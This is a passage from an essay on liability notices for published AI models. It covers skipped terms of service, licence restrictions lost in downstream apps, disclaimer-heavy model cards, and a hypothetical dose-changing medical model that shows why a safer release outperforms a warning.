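Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

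A developer trying out ten free models in an afternoon probably reads a notice more like students joining a social network than like a hospital choosing software, which has more reason to read carefully. A long notice is therefore mainly useful later, when a company's lawyer reviews the product or a court asks what the publisher knew.

### Notices that get lost

Terms can also disappear before they reach the people they apply to. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced 6,999 models into the code of GitHub applications. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the application's licence omitted restrictions that came with the model. Only 0.4% of repositories kept the obligations of AI-specific licences.

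The 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. When they used the European Commission's licence compatibility rules, the share fell to 3.2%, although those rules do not cover AI-specific restrictions. Many applications contain only the model's name and fetch the weights from Hugging Face when they run. Their developers have arguably not distributed the model, so they may not have broken its licence. But people who install these applications see the application's permissive licence and may never learn about the model's restrictions.

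Permissive licences require much less, usually only that developers keep the copyright notice and licence text. The 2026 audit of permissive licences found that even when a model came with both, only 5.75% of applications kept its copyright notice. Developers would probably leave out a liability notice in a separate file just as often.

### Making a notice harder to miss

A publisher should use a short summary to state the fault most likely to hurt someone, as the LetterClear notice does with doses. If the summary also contains a page of general disclaimers, readers will skip the warning too.

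The best time to show the summary is at download. A gating page can show it to people who use a browser, but developers often download models through code, so the loading software could print the summary the first time it fetches a model. It could also require developers to confirm the notice in their code, as Hugging Face's Transformers package requires them to set "trust_remote_code" before it runs Python code from a model's page. Some developers will copy the confirmation from an example without thinking, but anyone who later inspects the code will know that a notice exists.

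**Machine-readable fields** let software read parts of the notice. A hospital's computer could compare the hash of its model with the publisher's withdrawal list every morning and alert the staff to any match. An alert is safer than an automatic shutdown, which could stop work in every hospital that uses the model if the list contained a mistake. If the computer had no internet connection, someone would need to check the list by hand.

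**Derived models should inherit the notice.** When an author names a base model, the library could copy its notice to the new page, mark the old test results "not repeated for this version" and ask the author to explain any deletion. Jewitt, Li and colleagues estimated that developers could fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications by choosing a different licence, which suggests that many of these conflicts come from carelessness. Automatic copying would reduce careless omissions, but someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals could avoid it by not naming the base model.

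### Does a notice just shift the blame?

A publisher could use a notice mainly to protect itself, by listing every conceivable fault and a dozen duties for the user, then pointing to the list after an accident. Model cards already show signs of this. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2% of the limitations sections in the 100 most popular cards, compared with 11.6% of limitations sections overall. A typical disclaimer warned that a medical model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool".

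In the EU, listing every possible fault in a notice offers limited protection against injury claims. The Council of the EU's text rules out avoiding liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". A detailed notice can also help the victim, because it proves that the publisher knew about the fault. Lindenhof, for example, could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen a changed dose.

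This gives publishers a reason to stay vague. Libraries could counter it by displaying empty fields prominently, such as "Tests: none reported" next to the download button. Partnership on AI suggests that hosts could also check whether documentation is complete before they publish a model, though it warns that such reviews might turn a host into a publisher.

The objection still holds for duties that the user cannot perform. A clinic can compare a letter with the original, but it cannot "ensure that the model is free from bias", because it has neither the training data nor the staff. Each duty should go to whoever can best carry it out. In its guidance, Partnership on AI similarly names a main actor for each safeguard and often a supporting one. It makes the model provider mainly responsible for guidance on safe use, with support from those who adapt the model.

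Even a fair notice doesn't directly help the patient, who never downloaded the model or saw the notice, though it may help the patient's lawyer find the right company to sue.

### Why a warning does not replace a safer release

Lindenhof has software that catches 13 out of 14 changed doses, but it leaves that software out of the download and warns users instead. Suppose 100 clinics each use the download to rewrite 500 letters a week. At the rate in the notice, 350 of these 50,000 letters would contain a changed dose. The table compares a warning with a safer release, using invented but plausible guesses about how the clinics would react:

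| Lindenhof's choice | What the clinics do | Letters with a changed dose that reach a clinician each week |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 20 add an equally good dose check | 285 |
| Dose check included and switched on | 10 switch it off | About 58 |

The warning would work as well as the safer release only if it led about 90 of the 100 clinics to add a check. Clinicians would catch many of the remaining errors in both cases, but they are more likely to miss one when they have 285 to find.

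The Directive's rule on warnings and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, support the same conclusion. Under the Restatement, a manufacturer should adopt a reasonable safer design when a warning would leave a significant risk. A warning is appropriate for the risk that the safer design leaves, such as the 1 in 14 changed doses that the check misses.

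Warnings work even less well against deliberate misuse, because the person reading the warning is the one who intends the harm. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a prominent hazard notice might even attract people who want to make one. The publisher should keep that model's weights private until it has removed the ability.
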